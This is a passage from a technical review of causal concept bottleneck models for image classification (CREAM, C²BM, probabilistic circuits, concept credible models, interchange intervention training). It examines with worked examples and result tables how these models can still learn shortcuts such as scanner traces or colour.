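| Shoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The left half of the table is A_C and the right half is A_Y. The network multiplies each weight by the matching entry. If training would otherwise give "shoes" a weight of −2 for "T-shirt", the zero in that cell removes the connection. When several layers separate a concept from a class, CREAM gives each layer its own mask so that no path connects a pair whose entry is zero.

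CREAM takes features from a pretrained image network, which it keeps fixed. A linear layer turns these features into a short vector for each concept, plus a remainder for a side-channel. The score for "tops" depends on the vectors for "tops" and "clothes", but not on those for "goods" and "shoes". The probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts, such as "clothes" and "goods", sum to one.

In this example, the concepts can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, because both classes depend only on "tops". The side-channel adds one number to each class. If "tops" contributes 3 to both classes and the side-channel contributes 0.8 to "T-shirt" and −0.3 to "pullover", the totals are 3.8 and 2.7, and the model predicts a T-shirt. To keep the model from relying on the side-channel alone, training switches the whole side-channel off with probability p. A user can also switch it off later to get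 a prediction from the concepts alone.

The accuracies were:

| Test bed | Standard network | Ordinary bottleneck | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garments, 8 concepts | 92.7% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Garments, 11 concepts | 92.7% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 74.9% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 78.1% | 78.3% | 80.0% |

CREAM roughly matched the standard network everywhere. Its lead on CelebA is smaller than the standard deviation of its own results (3.1 points).

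To test for leakage, the researchers removed the side-channel and measured how far accuracy on the garments with eight concepts exceeded 60%, the accuracy that the concepts' true values support. They then removed one mask at a time, and repeated the test with each concept scored separately instead of making the scores of mutually exclusive concepts sum to one.

| Masks in place | Accuracy, exclusive concepts share a total | Accuracy, concepts scored separately |
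|---|---|---|
| Both | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Concept to class only | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Concept to concept only | 67.8% | 90.3% |

The test found no leakage with the concept-to-class mask. Without the mask, accuracy was up to 30 points higher than the concepts can support. The head was presumably using small variations in the scores for unrelated concepts, such as "shoes", to tell one kind of top from another.

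The mask doesn't rule out leakage. In the earlier example with three garments, a linear head told T-shirts, pullovers and coats apart using only the "top" score, and the mask would leave that connection in place. An accuracy below 60% doesn't rule out leakage either, because a model could gain a little accuracy from leakage and lose more through its mistakes.

The side-channel is a larger concern for someone looking for shortcuts. CREAM scored 92.4% with it and 57.4% without it, so about 35 points of accuracy came from features that the graph doesn't restrict, which could include the wall behind the garment. Raising p made the concepts more important relative to the side-channel, but accuracy on incomplete concept sets stayed close to the standard network's even when p was near 1. Dropout therefore trains the concepts to work without the side-channel, but it doesn't limit how much the side-channel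 contributes when it is on.

A side-channel can also hide a mistake in the graph from anyone who checks only the final predictions. On CUB, CREAM got only 86.9% of concept values right, compared with 95.2% for a bottleneck that predicts the concepts one after another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that a graph that doesn't match the true dependencies can limit a model's performance, and attributes CREAM's good accuracy on species to the side-channel.

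CREAM's graph doesn't have to be causal. Its graph for birds has arrows in both directions between back colour and wing colour, which a causal graph would more naturally treat as two effects of the species. The paper makes no causal assumptions and claims only to impose the expert's reasoning. Imposing that reasoning is enough for the rule about sand and camels, but the masks provide no basis for predicting what would happen if someone changed a concept in the world.

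### Computing each concept from its causes

De Felice and colleagues' model, C²BM (causally reliable concept bottleneck model), follows the arrows of the causal graph. It predicts the variables without parents from the image, and computes every other variable as a weighted sum of its parents:

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j, where j runs over the parents of i.

The weights θ_ij vary by image. An encoder turns the image into a vector for each variable, and a small network for that variable turns the vector into weights. Suppose the label is a radiologist's grade, its parents are bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and two knees have both findings. Weights of 1.2 and 0.8 give the first knee a grade of 2.0, and weights of 0.5 and 0.8 give the second a grade of 1.3. The sum is easy to read for each image, and the changing weights let the model represent nonlinear relationships.

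The changing weights also let the model bypass the graph. If traces of the mobile scanner raise the weight on bone spurs from 0.5 to 1.2, the scanner raises the grade by 0.7, even though the graph has no arrow from the scanner to anything. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function, whatever its graph. They present this as a strength, because the graph need not reduce accuracy. In their tests, C²BM did about as well as a standard network, scoring 74.7% against 75.0% on CelebA and 80.5% against 80.0% on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. The proof is also a reason for caution when using the graph to exclude a shortcut, because it shows that the graph determines which concepts appear in the sum, but not which features of the image set the weights.

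De Felice and colleagues' fairness test shows what the graph does control. It uses celebrity photographs in an invented casting decision. The role requires a pointy nose, but the hiring manager is biased towards attractive applicants. In the graph, "attractive" leads to "qualified", which stands for the manager's biased criteria, and both "qualified" and "pointy nose" lead to "should be hired". The only path from "attractive" to the decision runs through "qualified", so fixing the value of "qualified" should remove the influence of attractiveness.

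They measured this influence with the causal concept effect described earlier, before and after fixing "qualified". Afterwards, the effect was 0.0% in C²BM. In an ordinary bottleneck with a linear head, it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, and in one with a nonlinear head it barely changed, from 12.5% to 11.8%. An ordinary head connects "attractive" directly to the decision. If the head computes 0.2 × attractive + 0.5 × qualified, changing "attractive" from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 regardless of the value of "qualified".

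The zero follows from the way C²BM is built, so the test is more a check that the model works as designed than a finding about faces. The test also seems to change only the concept value inside the model and not the photograph, so the weights stay the same. Editing the face in the photograph could change the weights, and therefore the decision, even with "qualified" fixed. A company that wanted to remove this bias would also need to test edited photographs.

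### What changes when an expert corrects a concept

The graph also determines how far a correction spreads. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept does not change the other concept scores. The same is true of CREAM, because it computes "tops" from the vector behind "clothes", not from the value of "clothes". Correcting "clothes" therefore has no effect on the class, and only six of the eight garment concepts are worth correcting. In C²BM, correcting a concept changes every variable computed from it. De Felice and colleagues report that the accuracy of these variables improved more, and with fewer corrections, than in models without a causal graph.

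In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) use chains of concepts for a different purpose, which is to make the model's reasoning visible, whether or not it matches the world. For example, a model might predict heart attacks through the chain lung cancer → smoking → heart attack, although smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. A user who can see the chain can still work out what the model would predict if a concept in the chain had a different value.

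These models don't require anyone to know beforehand which concepts directly cause the label, so in principle any concept may help to predict any other. The model might then need "smoking" to predict "lung cancer" and "lung cancer" to predict "smoking". Dominici and colleagues avoid this circularity by giving each variable a copy. The model predicts the copies from the image, then predicts each variable from the copies of the others and a vector specific to that variable. When an expert corrects a variable, the model replaces that variable's equation with the corrected value, which removes the arrows into the variable but keeps the arrows out of it. Dominici and colleagues report that such corrections improved both the predictions and the explanations for individual cases. An auditor could also look for an arrow from "scanner" to "grade", if "scanner" is one of the variables.

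Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, keep the network that reads the image separate from the causal graph. The network estimates the probability of each value of each concept. A *probabilistic circuit*, built from the graph, calculates exact probabilities for the concepts and the label through a fixed series of additions and multiplications. After a correction, the model combines the two sources:

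P(a) ∝ N(a)^(1 − α) × G(a)^α.

Here, a is a combination of concept values. N(a) is the probability of a according to the network, with the corrected value inserted. G(a) is its probability according to the circuit when someone sets the corrected concept to that value. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the circuit gets.

Suppose the graph has an arrow from past injury to bone spurs. The network predicts a bone spur with 20% probability, and an expert then corrects "past injury" to "yes". In an ordinary bottleneck, the bone spur probability stays at 20%. Suppose the circuit's probability of a bone spur after an injury is 60%. With α = 0.3, the combined odds are 0.2^0.7 × 0.6^0.3 to 0.8^0.7 × 0.4^0.3, or about 0.278 to 0.650, so the combined probability is 30%. With α = 0.9, it is 56%.

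This formula is an approximation because the exact answer would require the probability of the image under the intervention, which no existing model can calculate for real images. Chen and Zhao prove that the model's average error is at most (1 − α) times the network's error, plus α times the circuit's error, plus the error in predicting the label from the concepts. The circuit therefore lowers this limit when it is more accurate than the network, although a lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error.

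The results fit this analysis. On ordinary test data, the new model was clearly ahead only on MNISTAdd, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. When Chen and Zhao turned the images upside down, the share of digits the networks recognised fell from over 92% to less than 20%. With one digit corrected, the new model beat the next best by 23%. On upside-down faces from CelebA, with two of five attributes corrected, it led by 24%.

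The MNISTAdd result depends heavily on how Chen and Zhao made the data. In 80% of the images, the second digit is one more than the first (with 0 after 9). Anyone who knows this rule and the first digit can get the sum right 80% of the time without looking at the second. Accuracy on the upside-down images kept rising as α approached 1, the value at which the model ignores the network's predictions for everything the expert hasn't corrected. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from the rule. Clinical concepts are rarely so predictable from one another. The circuit also learns its probabilities from the training data, so it could apply a correlation that no longer holds.

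Chen and Zhao also tested a colour shortcut. Each digit had its own colour in training, and they reversed the assignment for the test. Before any correction, every model recognised less than 40% of the digits. The new model was the most accurate after corrections, but its predictions don't use the causal links between concepts until someone corrects a concept. The method makes an expert's corrections more effective, but it doesn't stop the network from learning the colour shortcut.

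An expert who corrects the model by marking a bone spur as present has usually seen the spur in the X-ray, and seeing an effect is evidence about its cause. If 30% of patients have a past injury, and bone spurs occur in 60% of those patients and 10% of the others, then a bone spur raises the probability of a past injury from 30% to 72%. In a model that treats the correction as an intervention, the circuit cuts the arrow into "bone spur" and leaves "past injury" at 30%. That would be right if someone had created the spur, but it ignores evidence about past injury when the expert has only observed the spur.

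Stochastic concept bottleneck models instead learn how concepts vary together and update all of them after a correction. De Felice and colleagues object that such updates also spread spurious correlations. If "mobile scanner" is one of the concepts, confirming a bone spur would make the model more confident that the hospital had used that scanner. Treating corrections as interventions is therefore safer when the data contain a shortcut, but less informative when they don't. Chen and Zhao's circuit can calculate the effect of a correction either way.

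The model also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, and that the label does not cause any of the concepts. The second assumption holds when the label is a grade that a radiologist assigns from the X-ray, because the findings determine the grade. It fails when the label is the disease itself, as in most diagnosis from symptoms.

### Penalising features outside the known concepts

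Wang and colleagues require much less causal knowledge. An expert provides a set of concepts that the shortcut doesn't affect, and the model may use any other feature of the image at a higher price. They call the result a *concept credible model*. Its prediction is

θ_c · f_c(x) + θ_x · f_x(x),

where f_c(x) contains the known concepts and f_x(x) contains features from the last layer of a standard network. Training minimises the prediction error plus λJ, where

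J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²).

Here ‖θ_c‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights on the known concepts, and ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the other features. If only one weight is nonzero and it equals 1, J is 1 when that weight is on a known concept and 2 when it is on any other feature.

This penalty resolves the tie in the linear example with the scanner S, where every predictor of the form (1 − t)C + U + tS fitted the training data perfectly. Mark the bone spur C as the known concept. For t between 0 and 1, the penalty is

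J = 1 + t + √((1 + t)² + (1 − t)²).

It equals 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 1, and it is also above 2.41 for negative t. The penalty therefore selects t = 0, the only predictor that doesn't use the scanner. The unnamed sign U keeps its weight because the prediction would be wrong without it.

The penalty applies equally to S, the scanner, and U, and S loses its weight only because it adds nothing to C. If S did add something, as when S equals U, the same penalty would apply to both and the model might use either. The result also depends on the penalty's strength, λ, which Wang and colleagues set to the largest value at which validation accuracy is not significantly worse than a standard network's.

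They also tried a simpler two-stage method that fits an ordinary bottleneck and then trains a second model on the bottleneck's errors. In the linear example, the bottleneck accounts for C, leaving only U, which the second model can explain without the scanner. But if the scanner is correlated with U, the second model can learn to use it.

On the CUB images in which the level of noise depended on the species, the accuracies were:

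| Model | With the shortcut | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Known concepts and other features, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Known concepts and other features, with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Two stages | 75.6% | 76.0% |

The penalised model was as accurate as the standard network on noisy images and lost less than a point on clean ones. On clean images, it was 5.5 points more accurate than the same model without the penalty. Most of the improvement over the standard network, about 14 points, came from giving the model the known concepts.

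In the edema experiment, the "known concepts" were 2,048 unnamed activations from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart. The penalised model still did consistently better than the alternatives, so the method needs a representation that the expert trusts, but not necessarily one that a person can read. This makes the method easier to apply but less useful for explaining a prediction. Wang and colleagues recommend the penalty over the two-stage method, partly because it did better on their clinical data, and advise examining what the other features contain.

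This early result, from 2022, used planted shortcuts and standard networks of the time. Later models also try to use unnamed features without depending on them too much. CREAM randomly switches off its side-channel, and the model Espinosa Zarlenga proposed in 2026 penalises label errors when every concept has its true value. Both encourage the head to use the named concepts, but neither specifically penalises a feature that adds nothing to them. CREAM's 72.9% on CUB is not comparable with the 75.2% here because its test did not involve the noise shortcut, so it is unclear whether the newer methods would handle that shortcut better.

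### Training hidden states by swapping them

A network can also learn to follow a causal model without a separate concept layer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, match each variable of a causal model with a group of the network's activations. Their method, *interchange intervention training*, then works as follows:

1. Take two inputs, a "base" and a "source", and run the network on both.
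2. Run the network on the base again, but replace the activations matched to one variable with those from the source.
3. Make the same replacement in the causal model, and calculate its output.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that its output moves closer to the causal model's.

Their smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The causal model has a variable for each input and combines them with "and". The network has two hidden activations:

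h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. If we replace h₁ for the base input (0, 1) with its value for the source input (1, 0), the network and the causal model disagree. In the causal model, the first variable becomes 1 and the second stays 1, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, so h₁ + h₂ − 1 is −0.05 and the output is "false".

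No ordinary test would find this error, because no input produces that pair of activations. The network matched the causal model on 81.25% of all possible swaps. One training step on such a swap raised this to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is an accurate simplified description of how the network computes its answer. Large networks don't reach zero loss, and there are too many pairs to try them all, so researchers measure how often the network's output matches the causal model's over a sample of swaps.

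One of their larger experiments used images of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images left out certain digits at each of those three positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, so a network had to learn the general rule to do well on the test.

| Training | Correct test answers | Agreement after swaps |
|---|---|---|
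| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra images with quarters swapped | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swapped activations, same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swapped activations, any position | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swapped activations, any position, plus predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The second row resembles the training of a concept bottleneck, since the network learns to predict each digit as well as the answer. This training alone did not help. Swapping activations helped only when they could move between positions, which let the network practise with, for example, a 1 at the top right. Cutting up the images and rearranging the pieces gave most of the same benefit. The gain therefore depended on the extra knowledge that all four positions contain the same kind of variable, which has no obvious equivalent in a graph of knees and scanners.

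Swapping has a clearer advantage in a language task where a network judges how two sentences are related. Training on rearranged sentences produced perfect answers but low agreement with the causal model after swaps. Training on swapped activations brought both accuracy and agreement close to 100%. A network can thus answer correctly without computing the answer the way the causal model describes, and training on rearranged examples may not change that.

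The results also depend on which activations are matched to which variable. With the four digits, each variable had to be matched to the part of an early layer directly above its image, and later layers didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that results can vary with the match. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for changing activations inside a network, supports this kind of training, which makes it easier to try several matches.

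None of Geiger and colleagues' three main tasks has a planted shortcut like a scanner. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version closer to that problem. The source differs from the base only in a variable that is irrelevant in the graph, and training adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary loss if the swap has the wrong effect on the output. For knees, one could take two images from different scanners that show the same findings and train the network to give the same grade when their activations are swapped.

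Without such pairs, the method still restricts part of the network. In the earlier example, the hospital used the mobile scanner for every knee with a bone spur and for no others. When the base has a spur and the source does not, swapping only the activations matched to "bone spur" lowers the causal model's grade. If the network were reading the scanner through its other activations, its grade would stay too high, and training would correct this. But the activations matched to "bone spur" may respond only to the scanner, in which case every swap would still give the right answer.

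The table lists what each method requires and which routes to a shortcut remain open.

| Method | Needs | Restricts | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Concept labels and a list of permitted connections | Which concepts influence each other and each class | The side-channel, and how the encoder detects each concept |
| C²BM | Concept labels and a causal graph | Which concepts enter each weighted sum | How the image sets the weights |
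| Causal concept graph models | Concept labels, but no prior list of direct causes | Predictions have to run through visible chains of concepts | Whether those chains match the world |
| Causal neural probabilistic circuits | Concept labels and a graph without hidden common causes | How a correction spreads to other concepts | Shortcuts in predictions that nobody corrects |
| Concept credible models | Concepts that the shortcut doesn't affect | The weight on all other features | Shortcuts that add information to the known concepts |
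| Interchange intervention training | A causal model, its variables' values for each example, and matching activations | How the output responds to those activations | Which features of the image produce them |

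## What a correct causal graph leaves undetermined

Suppose an expert has drawn the right graph for the knee, and a model's grade depends only on bone spurs and joint space, as the arrows require. The model can still detect bone spurs from traces of the mobile scanner, or combine the two findings in the wrong way. An arrow from "bone spur" to "grade" means that bone spurs influence the grade, but it doesn't specify which pixels show a bone spur or how much a bone spur should add to the grade.

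### Why any graph permits any function

C²BM can approximate any function of the image, whatever its graph, because the weights on each concept's parents depend on the image. The proof by De Felice and colleagues works down the graph:

1. A neural network computes each variable without parents directly from the image, and a large enough network can approximate any function.
2. A variable with one parent equals the parent's value times a weight. Another network computes that weight from the image, so the product can also approximate any function.
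3. If a variable has several parents, the weights can be zero for all but one of them, which leads back to the previous case.
4. The same argument then applies to the next level of the graph, and so on down to the label.

In an invented example, the only arrow into "severe arthritis" comes from "bone spur", whose score is 2 if a spur is present and −2 if not. The model predicts severe arthritis when its output is positive.

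| Bone spur | Scanner | Spur score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Mobile | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Present | Fixed | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Absent | Mobile | −2 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Absent | Fixed | −2 | 1.5 | −3 |

The output depends entirely on the scanner, although the graph has no arrow from the scanner to anything. (This only works if the spur score is never exactly zero, because zero times any weight is zero.)

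The proof concerns what the model can compute, which may differ from what it learns. A test on Asia, the small lung disease network, shows that models do learn to use this freedom. De Felice and colleagues removed every concept except smoking and had the models predict shortness of breath. The input was a noisy numerical code made from the network's variables, so it still contained information about bronchitis and lung cancer.

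| Model | Accuracy, all concepts | Accuracy, smoking only |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Bottleneck, linear head | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Bottleneck, nonlinear head | 71.2% | 58.6% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 70.7% | 61.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| C²BM | 71.4% | 70.8% |

The three bottlenecks that had to rely on the smoking score lost 9 to 15 points. C²BM lost less than one, so it must have used other information from the input. The result was similar on the Alarm network. With most concepts removed, C²BM scored 60.5%, compared with 62.8% for the unrestricted network and 52.7% for the linear bottleneck.

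De Felice and colleagues attribute this to the part of the model that sets the weights. In Asia, the extra information was genuine evidence, such as bronchitis, but traces of a scanner could reach the label in the same way. The weights therefore act as a side-channel that is harder to remove than CREAM's. A hospital can switch off CREAM's side-channel and keep the concepts, but C²BM can't use the concepts without its weights. A rough substitute for switching off the weights would be to replace each one with its average over many images and measure how much accuracy falls, although this would also remove legitimate variation in the weights.

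A correct causal graph does not determine even the sign of an effect. In De Felice and colleagues' example of the model's reasoning, the model assigns a 99% probability to a patient having lung cancer, yet predicts no shortness of breath. This happens because a strong negative weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer" outweighs a positive weight on bronchitis. The graph correctly includes the arrow from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" to shortness of breath, but a doctor would expect lung cancer to make shortness of breath more likely. De Felice and colleagues claim only to approximate the results of the true formulas, not to recover the formulas themselves.

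Using the same weights for every image would prevent the failure from arising this way. It wouldn't affect the encoder, which can cause the same kind of failure by itself.

### Coloured digits with the right graph

De Felice and colleagues' test on Colored MNIST shows such a failure. In the training data, all the odd digits were green and the even digits were red or blue. After the language model deleted the connection between colour and parity, C²BM's graph had an arrow to parity from the digit but not from its colour. For the test, the researchers made the even digits green and the odd ones red or blue.

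Every model failed, including C²BM. De Felice and colleagues explain that the encoders don't handle the change in colours, so all the models still reproduce the correlation from training.

Correct digit labels didn't prevent this because the training images contain only 15 of the 30 possible combinations of ten digits and three colours. Odd digits appear only in green, and even digits only in red or blue. The test images contain exactly the other 15 combinations. An encoder could therefore use colour to narrow the options, choosing only among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 when the digit is green. It would classify every training digit correctly but could never recognise a green 4. If it classified the 4 as a 9, the head would correctly map 9 to odd. Colour would then affect the predicted parity through the digit score, even though the graph has no arrow from colour to parity.

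When the researchers replaced the predicted digit with the true one, C²BM's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. Supplying the true colour didn't change any model's accuracy, presumably because the models had already recognised it. The 90% measures the head's performance, since the digit alone determines whether the answer is odd or even. The remaining errors may come from the weights, which still depend on an image with a misleading colour.

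Preventing the failure would require applying the knowledge about colour to the pixels. Converting the images to plain black and white would make a green 4 identical to a red one before either reached the encoder. This is easy for colour, but nobody has an equally simple filter for every trace that a scanner might leave.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In the coloured digits, the labels were correct but covered only half the combinations. A model trained without concept labels can learn the wrong concepts even when the training data contain every combination and the head follows a correct rule.

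Researchers have studied this problem mostly in *neuro-symbolic* models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and a logical rule derives the label from them. Usually only the labels are available for training. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should, so the mistake can't be detected from its training labels. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

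Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The predicted concepts fit the training labels as well as possible but differ from the true concepts. Unlike a scanner shortcut, a reasoning shortcut can occur without a spurious correlation. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns that even plentiful, noiseless data and a complete, correct rule may not prevent it.

A small example lets us count the shortcuts. Suppose there are two true concepts, each 0 or 1, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model is given this rule and trained on all four combinations with correct labels, but it has no concept labels.

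An encoder can map each of the four true combinations to any of four predicted ones, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. The label is 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). To get the labels right, the encoder has to map each combination to one with the same label. That leaves two choices for each combination, or 2⁴ = 16 maps. Only one of them gets every combination right. Another predicts (0, 0) whenever the label is 0 and (1, 0) whenever it is 1, so its first concept is just the label and its second is always 0.

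Now suppose each predicted bit can depend only on its own true bit. For each bit, the encoder can copy it, flip it, or always predict 0 or 1. A constant prediction fails because changing either true bit has to change the label. Copying one bit and flipping the other gives the wrong label every time. The encoder must therefore copy both bits or flip both, and a single concept label for one bit of one image rules out flipping both.

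Separate reading makes that one label much more useful. Without separate reading, the label would determine the prediction for only one of the four combinations, leaving 8 of the 16 maps possible. All four combinations would need a label for the first bit to leave only one map.

Marconato and colleagues give a general formula. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α the map from true to predicted concepts, and β the rule. The number of maps that fit the labels is the number for which

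β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Each combination in the data adds a condition, so a dataset with fewer combinations permits at least as many shortcuts.

They tested a version with three bits, for which 4⁸ = 65,536 maps preserve the label. They trained 30 accurate models with each of three methods, and every model learned a shortcut. When they made the models read each bit separately, none did. A model that reads each bit separately could still flip any two of the three without changing the label, so the models probably used the same network for every bit, as Marconato and colleagues suggest for concepts of the same kind. A shared network would have to flip all three bits or none, and flipping all three changes the label. With two bits, sharing a network would not have helped, because flipping both preserves the label.

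Separate reading also fails when the data contain too few combinations. In another test, the task was to add two handwritten digits, but the training data had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The models could exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. One method reached an F1 score of 0.99 for the sums and 0.002 for the digits. (The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

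The problem also appears in real photographs. Marconato and colleagues trained a model on driving scenes with 21 concepts and a set of traffic rules that its predictions could not break. Without concept labels, it scored 0.71 for the car's actions and 0.39 for the concepts, so a model that obeys every rule may still be wrong about what is on the road. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 0.61 and the action score fell to 0.68.

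*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two concepts that can trade places without violating any constraint. In the knee graph, for example, bone spurs and a narrowed joint space each have only one arrow, from arthritis, so a model that swapped their names would still fit the graph. An expert can look for such pairs before training and label them first.

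### The conditions for learning the right concepts

A causal graph is less specific than a logical rule, because it shows which concepts affect the label but not how. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks that share a graph. In both, the model sees two handwritten digits, and the label depends on both digits. In one task the label is their sum, and in the other it is whether the sum is odd. The table gives F1 scores for models trained without concept labels.

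| Task | Rule | Label | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sum | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Odd or even sum | Supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Odd or even sum | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The models learned the digits almost perfectly from the sums but poorly from whether the sums were odd. The graph is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rule. A sum provides far more information about two digits than its parity does.

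Most concept models, including C²BM and ordinary bottlenecks, learn the head as well as the encoder. This adds a second source of error, because a wrong head can compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*. With digits restricted to 0–4, they count 64 shortcuts for the second task if the model is given the rule, and about 100,000 if it has to learn the rule.

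Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct head either. In the XOR example, suppose (0, 1) never occurs in training. A head that subtracts the second bit from the first gives the right answer for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but for (0, 1) it gives −1 instead of 1. Bortolotti and colleagues ran a similar test with digits, leaving all pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one out of training and then testing a bottleneck on those pairs. "Rule supervision" means that they also trained the head directly on true concepts and labels.

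| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All four models looked equally good on familiar pairs. Only the one with both kinds of supervision worked on the new pairs, so neither the right encoder nor the right head is enough on its own.

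Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that a model will learn the intended concepts and head under four conditions:

- Each image has exactly one correct set of concept values, which a good enough encoder can read from it.
- The concept values determine the label without any uncertainty.
- The head never becomes more confident in a label because the encoder has divided its probability between two sets of concept values that lead to different labels.
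- No unintended combination of a deterministic encoder and head gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data.

If all four conditions hold, every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible learns the intended concepts. It may learn them in a different order or with "present" and "absent" reversed, as long as the head compensates, so someone still has to match the learned concepts to their names.

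Medical data will often violate the first two conditions. Two radiologists may disagree about a faint bone spur, and patients with the same listed findings can have different degrees of arthritis. The model might still learn the right concepts, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The fourth condition is hard to check because even ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, and there are far too many possible encoders to go through one by one.

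Concept labels, more complete training data and additional tasks can also rule out wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that only the correct map remains if every concept has a label and the training data contain every combination. The coloured digits met the first requirement but not the second. Training on several tasks also helps, because the concepts have to work for all of them. In one of their tests, a model that learned only to add digits had a concept score of 0, while one that learned to add and multiply them reached 0.998. A hospital could train one encoder for both arthritis and gout. Gout causes swelling but not bone spurs, so the second task would help separate the two signs.

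These results mostly concern confusion among the listed concepts. Marconato and colleagues allow for other features, such as handwriting style, that affect the image but not the label. They assume these features are independent of the concepts. Scanner traces violate this assumption, because sicker patients more often get the mobile scanner. Leakage also remains possible. Almudévar and colleagues note that a score could, in the extreme case, encode the whole image and still predict its concept.

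### Wrong arrows and missing variables

The discussion so far has assumed a correct graph. If the graph is wrong, accuracy may not reveal it. De Felice and colleagues measured 66.4% accuracy for C²BM on the car insurance network, both with the true graph and with the graph from their pipeline, which had 18 wrong connections. They take results like this as evidence that the pipeline produces good graphs and that the model is robust. The approximation proof suggests a less favourable explanation, that the weights can make up for almost any graph. If so, high accuracy is weak evidence that the graph is right.

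Errors in the graph matter more when an expert corrects a concept. The pipeline's graph for Asia lacked the arrow from "been in Asia" to "tuberculosis". Without that arrow, no path leads from the patient's travel history to shortness of breath. The model keeps only concepts that have such a path, so a doctor who corrected the travel history would not change the prediction.

A false arrow has the opposite effect. Suppose nobody recorded age, and half the patients with a given degree of arthritis are older. Bone spurs and a narrowed joint space each occur in 60% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones, and the two are unrelated within each age group. Across both age groups, 50% of patients with a spur have a narrowed joint space, compared with 33% of those without one. Because of this difference, a search algorithm might add an arrow from bone spurs to joint space.

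When an expert then marks a spur that the model missed, the model raises the probability of a narrowed joint space from 33% to 50%. This inference is reasonable in the original group, where a spur suggests that the patient is older. In a clinic that sees only older patients, the probability is 60% with or without a spur, so the correction should not change the model's estimate. C²BM's graphs can't represent an unrecorded common cause such as age, and De Felice and colleagues leave this to future work.

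When scoring graphs, they penalise a false arrow four times as heavily as a missing one, because they argue that a false arrow can introduce a spurious correlation, whereas a missing one mainly reduces accuracy. This rule is sensible for a model with fixed weights. In C²BM, however, a missing arrow may not even reduce accuracy, because the weights can supply the same information from the image. The model then still uses the evidence, but an expert can no longer see it as a named concept or correct it.

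Wang and colleagues examined what happens when assumptions about the shortcut are wrong. Their first condition, invariance, follows from their causal graph, in which the scanner has no effect on the bone spur. The second condition, redundancy, does not follow from the graph, because even if every arrow is right, the scanner may provide information about the disease that the listed concepts lack.

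In tests on bird images, the concept credible models continued to outperform the others when either invariance or redundancy was violated, until the corruption was complete. Violating invariance amounts to adding an arrow that the graph doesn't show, from the noise to the concept scores. When redundancy was violated, the ordinary bottleneck's performance fell most, because it could use only the corrupted concepts.

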